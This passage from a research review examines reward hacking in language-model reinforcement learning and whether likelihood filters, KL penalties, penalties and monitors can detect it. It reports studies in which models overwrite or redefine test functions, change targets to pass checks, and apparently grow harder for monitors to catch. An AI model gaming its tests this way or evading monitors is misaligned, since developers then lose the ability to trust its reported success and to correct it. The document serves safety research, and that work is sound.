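| Novel correct solution | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1.25 |
| Common shortcut hack | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Rare exploit | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A cutoff of 0.1 on the ratio rejects both hacks and keeps both correct solutions. A minimum on the probability in the first column could not do this, because the shortcut is twice as probable there as the novel solution. An unusual idea is unusual under both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels in the ratio.

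None of the experiments described here deliberately filtered by this ratio, so these numbers only illustrate how such a filter might work. The accidental clipping in the lie-detector experiment came closest, but random prompts worked as well as meaningful ones there, so that result doesn't support the idea that the ratio itself identified the lies.

The filter will miss a hack if the model stumbles on a flaw in the tests without recognizing it as one, because the instruction will then hardly change the trajectory's probability. Training might also teach the model to ignore the instruction, so developers would probably need to compute both probabilities with a frozen copy of the model. Small differences also add up over a long trajectory. If permission to exploit flaws makes each token of an honest 1,000-token solution 1% less probable for reasons of style, the whole solution becomes about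 23,000 times less probable. That is enough to outweigh a single decision to overwrite the tests that is 1,000 times more likely with permission.

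## Can likelihood tell a reward hack from a useful discovery?

A better reference policy changes which trajectories are improbable, but the filter still treats improbability as a sign of hacking. Some improbable trajectories that pass the verifier are hacks, but others are legitimate solutions.

| | Likely under the reference | Unlikely under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| What was intended | Ordinary solution: kept, correctly | Discovery: removed, wrongly |
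| Reward hack | Common shortcut: kept, wrongly | Rare exploit: removed, correctly |

Let r_h be the fraction of all passing hacks that the filter removes, and r_g the fraction of all passing correct solutions that it removes. Filtering then multiplies the odds that a passing trajectory is a hack by

(1 − r_h) / (1 − r_g)

The filter lowers the share of hacks only if it removes a larger fraction of hacks than of correct solutions. If most hacks are common shortcuts, the fraction of hacks removed, r_h, stays small even when the filter catches every rare exploit.

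### Discoveries lost per hack removed

Suppose 10,000 trajectories pass the verifier, of which 1% are rare hacks, 5% are rare discoveries, and the rest are ordinary solutions. The filter removes 90% of the hacks and 40% of the discoveries.

| | Before | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hacks | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Discoveries | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Ordinary solutions | 9,400 | 0 | 9,400 |

The filter lowers the hack share from 1% to 0.1%, but it discards 2.2 discoveries for every hack because there are five times as many discoveries as hacks. It is still more than twice as likely to remove a given hack as a given discovery. To discard no more discoveries than hacks, it could remove at most 18% of the discoveries.

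Losing 2.2 discoveries per hack removed may be acceptable if a single exploit could dominate the training run. But a discovery may be the only legitimate success on a hard problem, where GRPO would have reinforced it most strongly. Developers could also send the 290 removed trajectories to a slower, stricter check instead of discarding them. About 31% of these are hacks, compared with 1% of all passing trajectories, so the check would find most of the hacks while examining few trajectories.

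None of this helps with common shortcuts. If 1,000 of the 9,400 "ordinary solutions" were really shortcuts, the hack share would fall only from 11% to 10.4%.

### A Wordle test with exact probabilities

The removal rates above are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody can list everything a language model might write. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an online post from 2026, avoids this problem by using a small game. In Wordle, the player has six turns to guess a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The player was a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose guesses were restricted to a list of 156 words, so the software could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

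The reference policy learned first from a rule-based solver and then through GRPO. The proxy reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true reward gave more credit for faster wins. The proxy was flawed but plausible, since it had a 0.67 correlation with the true reward in the reference policy's own games. A policy counted as a hacker if it had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the model from which GRPO had started.

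Seven attempts to produce a reward-hacking model with GRPO failed. In the early attempts, exploiting the proxy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than honest play, and some runs produced better players instead. The author then rewarded the sum of the tile scores rather than their average, so that dragging out a game earned 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast win. Average game length rose to six turns partway through this run but fell back to 3.75 by the end. Removing the KL penalty did not produce a hacker either.

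The author therefore fine-tuned the model on games played by a script that chose words for their expected tile score and avoided words that might end the game. Four of the resulting policies met the definition of a hacker. One of them won 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but it won more slowly and its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Someone watching only the win rate would have thought the policy had improved. The author withdrew a fifth policy after two repeat runs showed almost no change in true reward when tested with a less noisy method.

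The next step was to see whether games logged from the reference policy could reveal the hackers. The author recorded 2,000 games, mixing in 15% random guesses so that every word had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001. Each game then got an importance weight w, its probability under the policy being tested divided by its probability under the policy that produced the log. The effective sample size measures how many games still count after weighting. As a fraction of the n logged games, it is usually defined as

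(Σ w)² / (n × Σ w²)

It equals 1 if all games have the same weight and 1/n if one game has all the weight. The author also measured how often each policy chose words whose probability under the reference was at or near the minimum of 0.001.

| Policy tested | True reward | Effective sample size | Guesses at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained like the reference, with other settings | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
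| Trained on the flawed proxy, but not a hacker | Slightly lower | 0.48 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on its highest-proxy games | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Given more lessons from the solver | Much higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| The withdrawn hacker | About the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three hackers | Lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

A low effective sample size shows that a policy has moved far from the reference, which can happen through hacking or through learning to play well. It was 0.00 for all three hackers tested, but also for the withdrawn policy, and it was only 0.03 for the best honest player, below the study's cutoff of 0.05 for a reliable estimate. Filtered behavior cloning had made another policy worse at the game, yet that policy's effective sample size was 0.12.

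To separate the effect of hacking from that of distance, the author compared the hacker that won more often with a benign policy whose importance weights had a similar variance. To pass the test, a statistic calculated from the weights had to track the estimated gap between proxy and true reward more closely than it tracked distance. None of the six statistics did, although several distinguished the two policies perfectly. The result is weak evidence either way, because the gap was estimated from the same weights that had made the hacker's other estimates unreliable.

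The share of guesses at the minimum, which was not among the six statistics, was more promising. It was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the policy that played badly without hacking, and 15–16% for the policies that hacked. The best honest policy had moved far from the reference, but mostly by choosing words that were also plausible under the reference.

We can use these shares to estimate the effect of a rough filter that rejects any game containing a guess at the minimum. If each game has five independent guesses, the filter would remove 56% of a hacker's games, 23% of the games of a benign policy with a 5% share, and 5% of the best honest player's games. At the base rates from the earlier example, it would discard about two hacks per discovery if discoveries resembled the best honest player's games, but about two discoveries per hack if they resembled the other benign policy's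 games. Whether likelihood can separate hacks from useful discoveries therefore depends mostly on how unlikely the discoveries are under the reference policy.

The pattern may also result partly from how the author built the hackers. Their script avoided words that might be the answer, while the reference had learned from a solver that favored those words. All the hackers exploited the same proxy, and none used an exploit that was already likely under the reference. The author also did not build a benign policy that systematically chose unusual words. Either kind of policy could break the pattern, though the author does not know whether such policies are possible. The weighting results come from a single random seed, and a Wordle game has at most six decisions, far fewer than a coding session.

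### Estimating the probability of an exploit

Plausible hacks exist in programming. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the tests in 3% of its solutions to a coding benchmark before any training, and in 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a different task, about a thirteenfold increase. If individual trajectories had similar probability ratios, a cap of 50 would not restrict the hack.

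Measuring the probability of a rarer hack by brute force takes a huge number of samples. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate it more cheaply for ten kinds of exploit in programming problems. Each problem had a flawed test and a hint that revealed the flaw. The method works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it on exploits, without showing it any reasoning.
2. Let the copy solve problems with reasoning, and save the first few words of that reasoning.
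3. Have the original model continue from these words, and record whether it produces an exploit.
4. Weight each exploit by the probability of the opening words under the original model, divided by their probability under the copy.

The weighting corrects for using openings that make exploits more likely. To test how well this worked, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on 14 other kinds of exploit and compared the estimates with measured rates at several points during training.

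| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The early probability estimates were 60 to 100,000 times too low, and the later ones exceeded 100%. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. The early estimates often depended on fewer than ten successful exploits with very uneven weights.

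The estimates were too low mainly because the saved openings missed the ways the model usually arrived at an exploit. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code that fooled the test. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words. A method that looks for deliberate cheating will therefore miss most exploits while they are still rare, which is when a filter would be most useful.

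The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The trend in the estimates ranked all 16 cases correctly. The trend in the log probability of example exploits, which is closer to what a likelihood filter uses, did no better than guessing. However, most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the task was mainly to recognize the model that had been trained to exploit. All the training was supervised, and the method remains untested on reinforcement learning.

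Even an accurate starting probability would not show how soon a hack will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with exploitable tests. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached this point earlier than models that initially hacked more often. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing.

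Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probabilities of solving each problem correctly, hacking it or doing something else. It repeatedly draws simulated attempts and updates the probabilities, using rules fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For eight new training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model, its median prediction of the onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the same setup. They also used the simulator to find a problem order that delayed the onset by 96.6%. The method needs a detector to label hacks in the original ten runs, but it can use labels that come too late or cost too much to apply to every attempt.

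### One behavior, many strings

The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that carry it out:

π_ref(behavior) = Σ π_ref(text), over every text with that behavior

A filter uses only one term of this sum. Suppose the ordinary correct solution in the coding example has a total probability of 10% and can be written in ten billion equally likely ways, so each version has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Suppose also that the exploit is a short command with a total probability of 0.01% and ten equally likely versions, so each version has a probability of 10⁻⁵. A floor of 10⁻⁸ would reject the ordinary solution and keep the exploit, even though the reference policy produces the ordinary solution a thousand times as often.

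Real exploits can also be short and predictable. In *Maco-RL*, the model retrieved the official fix with "git show", a command programmers type every day. Once a model has written the first word, the rest is easy to predict, and the text is the same whether the model is looking up a bug's history or copying its solution. Whether it was a hack depends on the purpose of the task, which the token probabilities do not record.

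Comparing two policies removes part of the problem, since the probability ratio of a text splits into two factors:

π(text)/π_ref(text) = [π(behavior)/π_ref(behavior)] × [π(text | behavior)/π_ref(text | behavior)]

Developers care about the first factor. The second measures how training has changed the wording, and it equals 1 if the wording has not changed. Over a long response, small changes in style can make the second factor far larger than the first, so a correct solution in an unfamiliar style may look more suspicious than a hack in a familiar one.

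One case in *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that a filter can penalize a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the error. A reward model placed a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem in the top 0.2% of all responses. A penalty for unfamiliar responses lowered its score, apparently because the answer did not follow the required format. A correct answer with the same formatting mistake would probably have received a similar penalty.

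The opposite failure is missing a hack because it comes with ordinary reasoning. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems where the correct answer was disguised as the problem number. In one case, the model wrote a plausible derivation that ended in the right answer, 6, but it answered 5 when the problem number was removed. The visible reasoning never mentioned the leak, so a filter that looks for improbable text would have had little to flag.

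Wang and colleagues' detector uses the gradient of the response's log probability instead of its value. It calculates this gradient for a small set of added parameters in five layers, compresses the result and sorts the responses into two clusters. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks. On programming problems, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, was about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. The detector worked less well once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to produce clusters of similar size.

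*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also looks inside a model. It flags responses whose internal representations in a reward model are far from those of the supervised model's responses. Differently worded versions of the same hack could be close together there, which would solve the wording problem. But the method still looks for outliers, so it might flag a discovery and would miss a hack that the supervised model often uses.

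### What low-probability tokens contribute

Among single tokens, probability does help to distinguish useful rare tokens from useless ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Under GRPO, the model gradually stopped using these words when it was uncertain. Rewarding randomness in general did not fix this, because it also encouraged words that made no sense in context, such as "cost" in the middle of a derivation.

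Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, useful words were on average more probable than meaningless ones throughout training, though the two groups overlapped. The proposed method therefore ignores any token with less than 2% of the top token's probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.012, so the method would keep "wait" at 0.03 and ignore "cost" at 0.004. It then discourages drops in the probability of the remaining rare tokens when they appear in failed attempts.

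With this protection, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 50.4% for GRPO with a reward for randomness. When Huang and colleagues removed the cutoff, training collapsed. Some filtering by likelihood can therefore improve exploration.

A likelihood cutoff that filters out nonsense will keep most reward hacks along with most discoveries. A reward hack has to produce a passing answer, which meaningless tokens rarely do, so its tokens usually make sense in context. For example, once a model has begun a command to edit a test file, the file's name is a highly probable next token.

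### Do useful solutions lie outside the base model's range?

The harm a likelihood filter does also depends on how rare the useful solutions are under the reference policy. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's familiar solutions more frequent, a filter that keeps solutions likely under the base model removes little of value. But the filter may remove the most valuable results of training if reinforcement learning finds solutions that the base model almost never produces.

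Researchers have mostly studied this question with pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The trained model's answers were also probable under the base model, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

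Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for mathematics, logic, factual questions and code. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not preserve the base model's range. Adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

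Other experiments suggest that gains and losses occur together. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised pass@256 above the base model's, by choosing training problems that the model could nearly solve.

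Despite these results, the base model may still have had a small chance of solving the problems. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Whether a solution is this rare or impossible for the base model hardly matters for a filter, because a solution this rare would already be at risk of removal.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the reported losses were statistically sound. Of nine public models, only one showed both a gain at small k and a loss at large k, and it did so narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests. Limits on response length had distorted some comparisons. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. With longer limits and new problems, two small models did fall behind their base model at large k, while two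 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

The real losses came from a small group of problems. Training improved success on hard problems on average, but the trained model could no longer solve 2–3% of the problems that the base model could, usually because it kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The reference probability of success is therefore a poor guide to how training will affect a particular problem.

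*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long solution needs many correct steps, so small improvements in each step can make the whole solution much more likely. With 20 independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the model solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 95%, the model solves it in 36%. The complete solution is then about 450 times as probable, even though no single step is new, so a cap of 100 on the trajectory's ratio would restrict it. A cap on each step's ratio would allow it, because each step is only about 1.36 times as probable as before.

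Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, a likelihood filter can block useful learning. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has that solution within its range by the usual pass@256 measure. Raising the solution's probability to 90% makes it about 230 times as likely as under the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most useful on such borderline problems, and that ordinary training can make a model lose the ability to solve them even without a filter.

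Developers who trust the verifier can filter on correctness alone. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) use a training target that removes every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in the base model's proportions, as ideal filtered behavior cloning does. They tested it on proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each step automatically, where hard theorems may have only unusual proofs. Training that penalized the model for missing any part of the target gave the best pass@256 of the methods they compared, with some loss of single-attempt accuracy. Lean checks improbable proofs as reliably as familiar ones, so there is little reason to reject a proof for being improbable. With a weak test suite, the same target would also preserve the base model's hacks in their original proportions.

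## What training does with the trajectories that pass

In theory, filtered behavior cloning and the KL penalty both keep the passing responses to a prompt in the same proportions as under the reference policy. In practice, training changes these proportions because it takes many small gradient steps on a network that shares its parameters across prompts. Hacks that pass the filter can come to dominate the model's responses or nearly disappear, and a model can learn to hack even from trajectories that contain no hacks.

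### Common responses crowd out rare ones

Even on a single prompt, gradient steps favor whichever passing response is already common, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities. If V is the pass rate, the log odds between two passing responses A and B change at a rate proportional to

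(1 − V) × (π(A) − π(B))

In the coding example, the ordinary solution starts with a probability of 10% and the common shortcut with 2%, so the ordinary solution's share of passes grows. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, hacks have fallen from 16.6% of passes to about 1%. If we swap the two starting probabilities, hacks rise from 83% of passes to 99%. In both cases, the novel solution falls from 0.8% of passes to less than 0.1%.

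Responses in a real network do not have separate scores, so reinforcing one also changes others. Moya and colleagues derived a condition that covers this case. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log probability of all correct responses, all hacks and all rejected responses. With q as the hack share, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so a larger share tends to cause further growth. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over failures also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, training might make a model concentrate more on getting the tests to pass, which could make honest solutions slightly more likely and hacks much more likely.

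A model can improve even as its hack share grows. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% while the hack share rises from 10% to 30%, correct responses increase from 36% to 56% of attempts. If the hack share instead rises to 60%, they fall to 32%. Moya and colleagues saw both outcomes in simulations of simple one-step decisions. When the hack share started at 10%, correctness improved throughout. From 30% it rose and then fell, and from 50% it fell throughout.

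Because of these dynamics, a filter that blocks a hack only early in training may still have a lasting effect. If an honest solution becomes more common than the hack in the meantime, later updates tend to widen its lead. Blocking a useful discovery early could have an equally lasting effect.

### Hacks that work on many prompts

When prompts share parameters, what happens to a hack on one prompt also depends on whether it works on the others. *Wrong the Same Way*, by Michael Li, Rohan Pandey and Ray Chen, studies this in a task small enough that the probability of every answer can be calculated exactly. A tiny transformer multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answers with one of 100 two-digit strings. On each prompt, the verifier accepts the right product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many prompts had the same wrong string, from one to all 64,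 without changing the verifier's error rate.

Suppose the shared wrong string is 97, which is not the product of any pair. When the model answers 97 on a prompt that accepts it, the advantage is 1 − V, and the update makes 97 more likely on other prompts too. On a prompt that rejects it, the advantage is −V, and the update makes 97 less likely everywhere. If a fraction u of the prompts accept 97 and the model gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

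u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

With u = 0.25, the push is +0.15 when the model passes 10% of the time and −0.35 when it passes 60% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a hack early and suppress it later. This calculation assumes that every prompt influences every other equally, and it covers only one of several effects of about equal size in the network.

Before reinforcement learning, the hack share was 12.8%, averaged over prompts. After training, it was 2.5% when each wrong string worked on only one prompt and 16.0% when the same string worked on all of them. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The rise to 16.0% is within the margin of error, since the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%. Other training settings amplified the hack share much more clearly.

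| Training method | Change in hack share, string works on one prompt | Change in hack share, string works on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimizer, learning rate chosen by verifier reward | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, learning rate three times higher | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

With plain gradient descent, the final hack share ranged from 5.1% for the narrowest hack to 100% for the universal one. At still higher learning rates, Adam amplified even the narrowest hack, so the outcome depends on more than how widely a hack applies.

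To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The hack share then hardly depended on how many prompts accepted the string. When all 64 prompts accepted it, the hack share fell by 9 points and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The strong KL penalty discussed earlier lowered accuracy in this task because it undid the suppression of the narrowest hack.

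These results complicate the case for filtering out exploits, because a filter that removes every trajectory containing an exploit removes the failed attempts along with the successful ones. If the exploit works on only a few prompts, training on the failures would have made it less likely, and the filter prevents that. DeepSeek-V3.2's mask drops only failed attempts, so it could remove the training signal that discourages the exploit while keeping the signal that reinforces it.

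The researchers also compared two ways to repair a verifier. The model and verifier initially shared two kinds of error: one wrong string accepted on every prompt, and a different wrong string accepted for each prompt. One repair removed the universal string, and the other removed all the individual strings, which eliminated the same number of errors. Training reached 98.7% accuracy with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

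Hack shares can also mislead when developers pool all the prompts. Suppose the model passes an easy prompt 50% of the time with a hack share of 10%, and a hard prompt 5% of the time with a hack share of 80%. Hacks make up 16% of all passes. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing either prompt's hack share, hacks make up 45%. The pooled hack share can therefore be higher at the optimum under a KL penalty even if no single prompt's share changes, because hard prompts supply more of the passes. In the multiplication task, this effect alone would add 5.7 percentage points to the pooled hack share.

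The transformer has only about 100,000 parameters, and its hacks came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning. In a language model, a shared hack would be the same approach used across tasks rather than an identical string. Rewriting the test file, for example, works on every task, whereas a leaky test suite accepts different wrong programs on each one. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that their result could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacks. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model.

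### Hacks inherited from earlier training

*Countdown-Code* examines a universal hack and shows how it can enter the reference policy. The task is to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and can rewrite both. It can pass by finding a correct expression, changing the target, or making the test always succeed. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem shows which it did.

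The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, which is the usual way to build a fine-tuning set. About 1.2% of those were hacks, which o4-mini produced without being encouraged to when it could not find an answer. The researchers then fine-tuned several smaller models on this data and trained them with GRPO.

Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, but several more did with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went from hack rates close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning to more than 96% by the end. But Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked even after seeing the same data. In a further test with 2,000 examples, raising the proportion of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% made smaller models start hacking sooner.

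The fine-tuning data also affected how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. A few examples can apparently teach a model a specific method, which reinforcement learning then makes dominant.

This is a problem for likelihood filtering because the reference is usually the fine-tuned model. If that model hacks at the 1.2% rate in its data, a rise to 96% is only an 80-fold increase, and a cap of 100 on the probability ratio would never apply. A policy that always used the hack would diverge from the reference by about 4.4 nats. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be less than half a percent of the reward for a pass.

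Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it worked much better. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method the researchers tried. Removing them requires a reliable check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed dataset.

Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also worked. Every hack in this environment changes one of the files, so a simple file comparison can detect it. The penalty subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a hack's reward of 1, so a hack still scored higher than a failure but lower than a correct solution. Hacking fell below 20%, and the model continued to get better at the task. Prompts that forbade changes to the tests reduced hacking faster but damaged performance, and the stricter prompt reduced the rate of correct solutions to zero.

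### Dropping a hack or penalizing it

A filter drops a trajectory, so the update neither encourages nor directly discourages what the model did, whereas a penalty keeps the trajectory and lowers its score. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt: one correct solution, one hack that passes, and six failures. The table shows the advantages under different treatments of the hack.

| Treatment of the hack | Correct solution | Hack | Each failure |
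|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 1, as a pass | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dropped before computing advantages | +2.45 | None | −0.41 |
| Scored 0, as a failure | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Scored −1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

Dropping the hack leaves its probability roughly unchanged, apart from the indirect effects of the other responses, while scoring it 0 or −1 lowers it. The choice between 0 and −1 matters most when no response in the group is correct. If the hack is the only pass, scoring it 0 makes all eight scores equal, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Scoring it −1 gives it an advantage of −2.65.

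*Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches and gives a fuller account of the Qwen3-4B experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. The model solved programming problems from LeetCode, and each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. A correct answer earned 3 points, and proper formatting earned another 0.5.

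Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses, or about one response every four training steps at 256 responses per step. Even at this rate, every run discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of responses they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Some bypassed the tests with a single "return", while others wrote new tests to match their own wrong answers.

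The researchers then added monitors to detect hacks and either penalized the flagged responses or screened them out. Each combination had three runs.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | No run above 20% hacking | Hacking took over in two runs |

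The 0.9% in the top row is surprising, since screening with perfect labels removed every successful hack. But the screening kept responses that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, because the monitor counted those as correct. Training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution, and full hacks slowly increased too. A likelihood filter has the same weakness, because a behavior can spread through the trajectories the filter keeps.

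Penalties made the model more cautious about related behavior, but they did more damage than screening when the monitor was wrong. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole response, including parts unrelated to the hack. At the same monitor accuracy, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. With perfect labels, both methods led to better coding performance than ordinary training in an environment without the loophole. The researchers could not fully explain this result.

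Screening failed when the monitor flagged too many responses. In one run, it removed more than half of them, leaving few for each update. Correct solutions were rare on these problems, so the few hacks the monitor missed were often the highest-scoring responses left, and hacking took over within a few steps. A strict likelihood filter could fail in the same way if most of the passing trajectories it kept were common shortcuts.

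Penalties can fail by being too small. In one run, the monitor caught 90% of hacks, and each hack it caught lost the 3 points for correctness. The average hack therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

compared with 0.5 for a properly formatted wrong answer, so training still favored hacking over honest failure. In general, if the monitor misses a fraction m of the hacks, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing divided by 1 − m, which is 3.33 points here. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would reduce the average hack to −0.1 points, though it would also hurt innocent responses more.

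Training may also have taught the models to avoid detection. In runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many mistakes. There were too few runs to establish the cause. But any imperfect filter creates some selection for evasion, because only the hacks that get past it earn a reward. With a likelihood filter, these are the hacks that have a high enough likelihood under the reference policy.

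The study also tested inoculation prompting, which invites the model to hack during training and removes the invitation afterward. The aim is for the model to associate hacking with the invitation and behave normally without it. Results varied greatly between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

The screening experiment left some test-overwriting in the training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the final answers were all clean, but a model still learned to hack after its prompt changed between generation and training. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test each and told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them. It special-cased them 28% of the time. The researchers filtered out these hacks with a language-model judge and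 a manual check, which left 146 responses.

Hacking increased only when the researchers removed the instruction before fine-tuning, and it decreased when they kept the instruction in the prompt. The answers were identical in both cases, so the difference came from how they related to the prompt. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the responses, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. This was more attention than the model would normally have given the tests under the neutral prompt, and fine-tuning made it habitual.

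The researchers checked whether the data carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up. Fine-tuning on the same responses also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, but by less than fine-tuning with the instruction did. The effect on other models suggests that the visible reasoning was at least partly responsible. Readers commenting on the post proposed testing this more directly by removing the reasoning and training on the code alone. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack.

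The experiment shows that training on a response can make the model more likely to exploit tests even if the response is correct and perhaps fairly likely under the reference policy. Comparing the response's probability under a prompt that allows exploits and one that forbids them might catch some of these cases, because reasoning about how to satisfy a wrong test should be more likely when exploits are allowed. The comparison would not catch responses that contain no such reasoning.

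Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, suggests that data can look harmless and still cause harm in training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced the effect with bad advice and with reinforcement learning, but also with harmless or unrelated data. The size of the effect is uncertain, because many studies measure it with fifty questions or fewer, and the result depends on which questions they ask. Still, a filter that judges one trajectory at a time cannot rule out harm that arises only from training on the whole set.

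### What the training record cannot reveal

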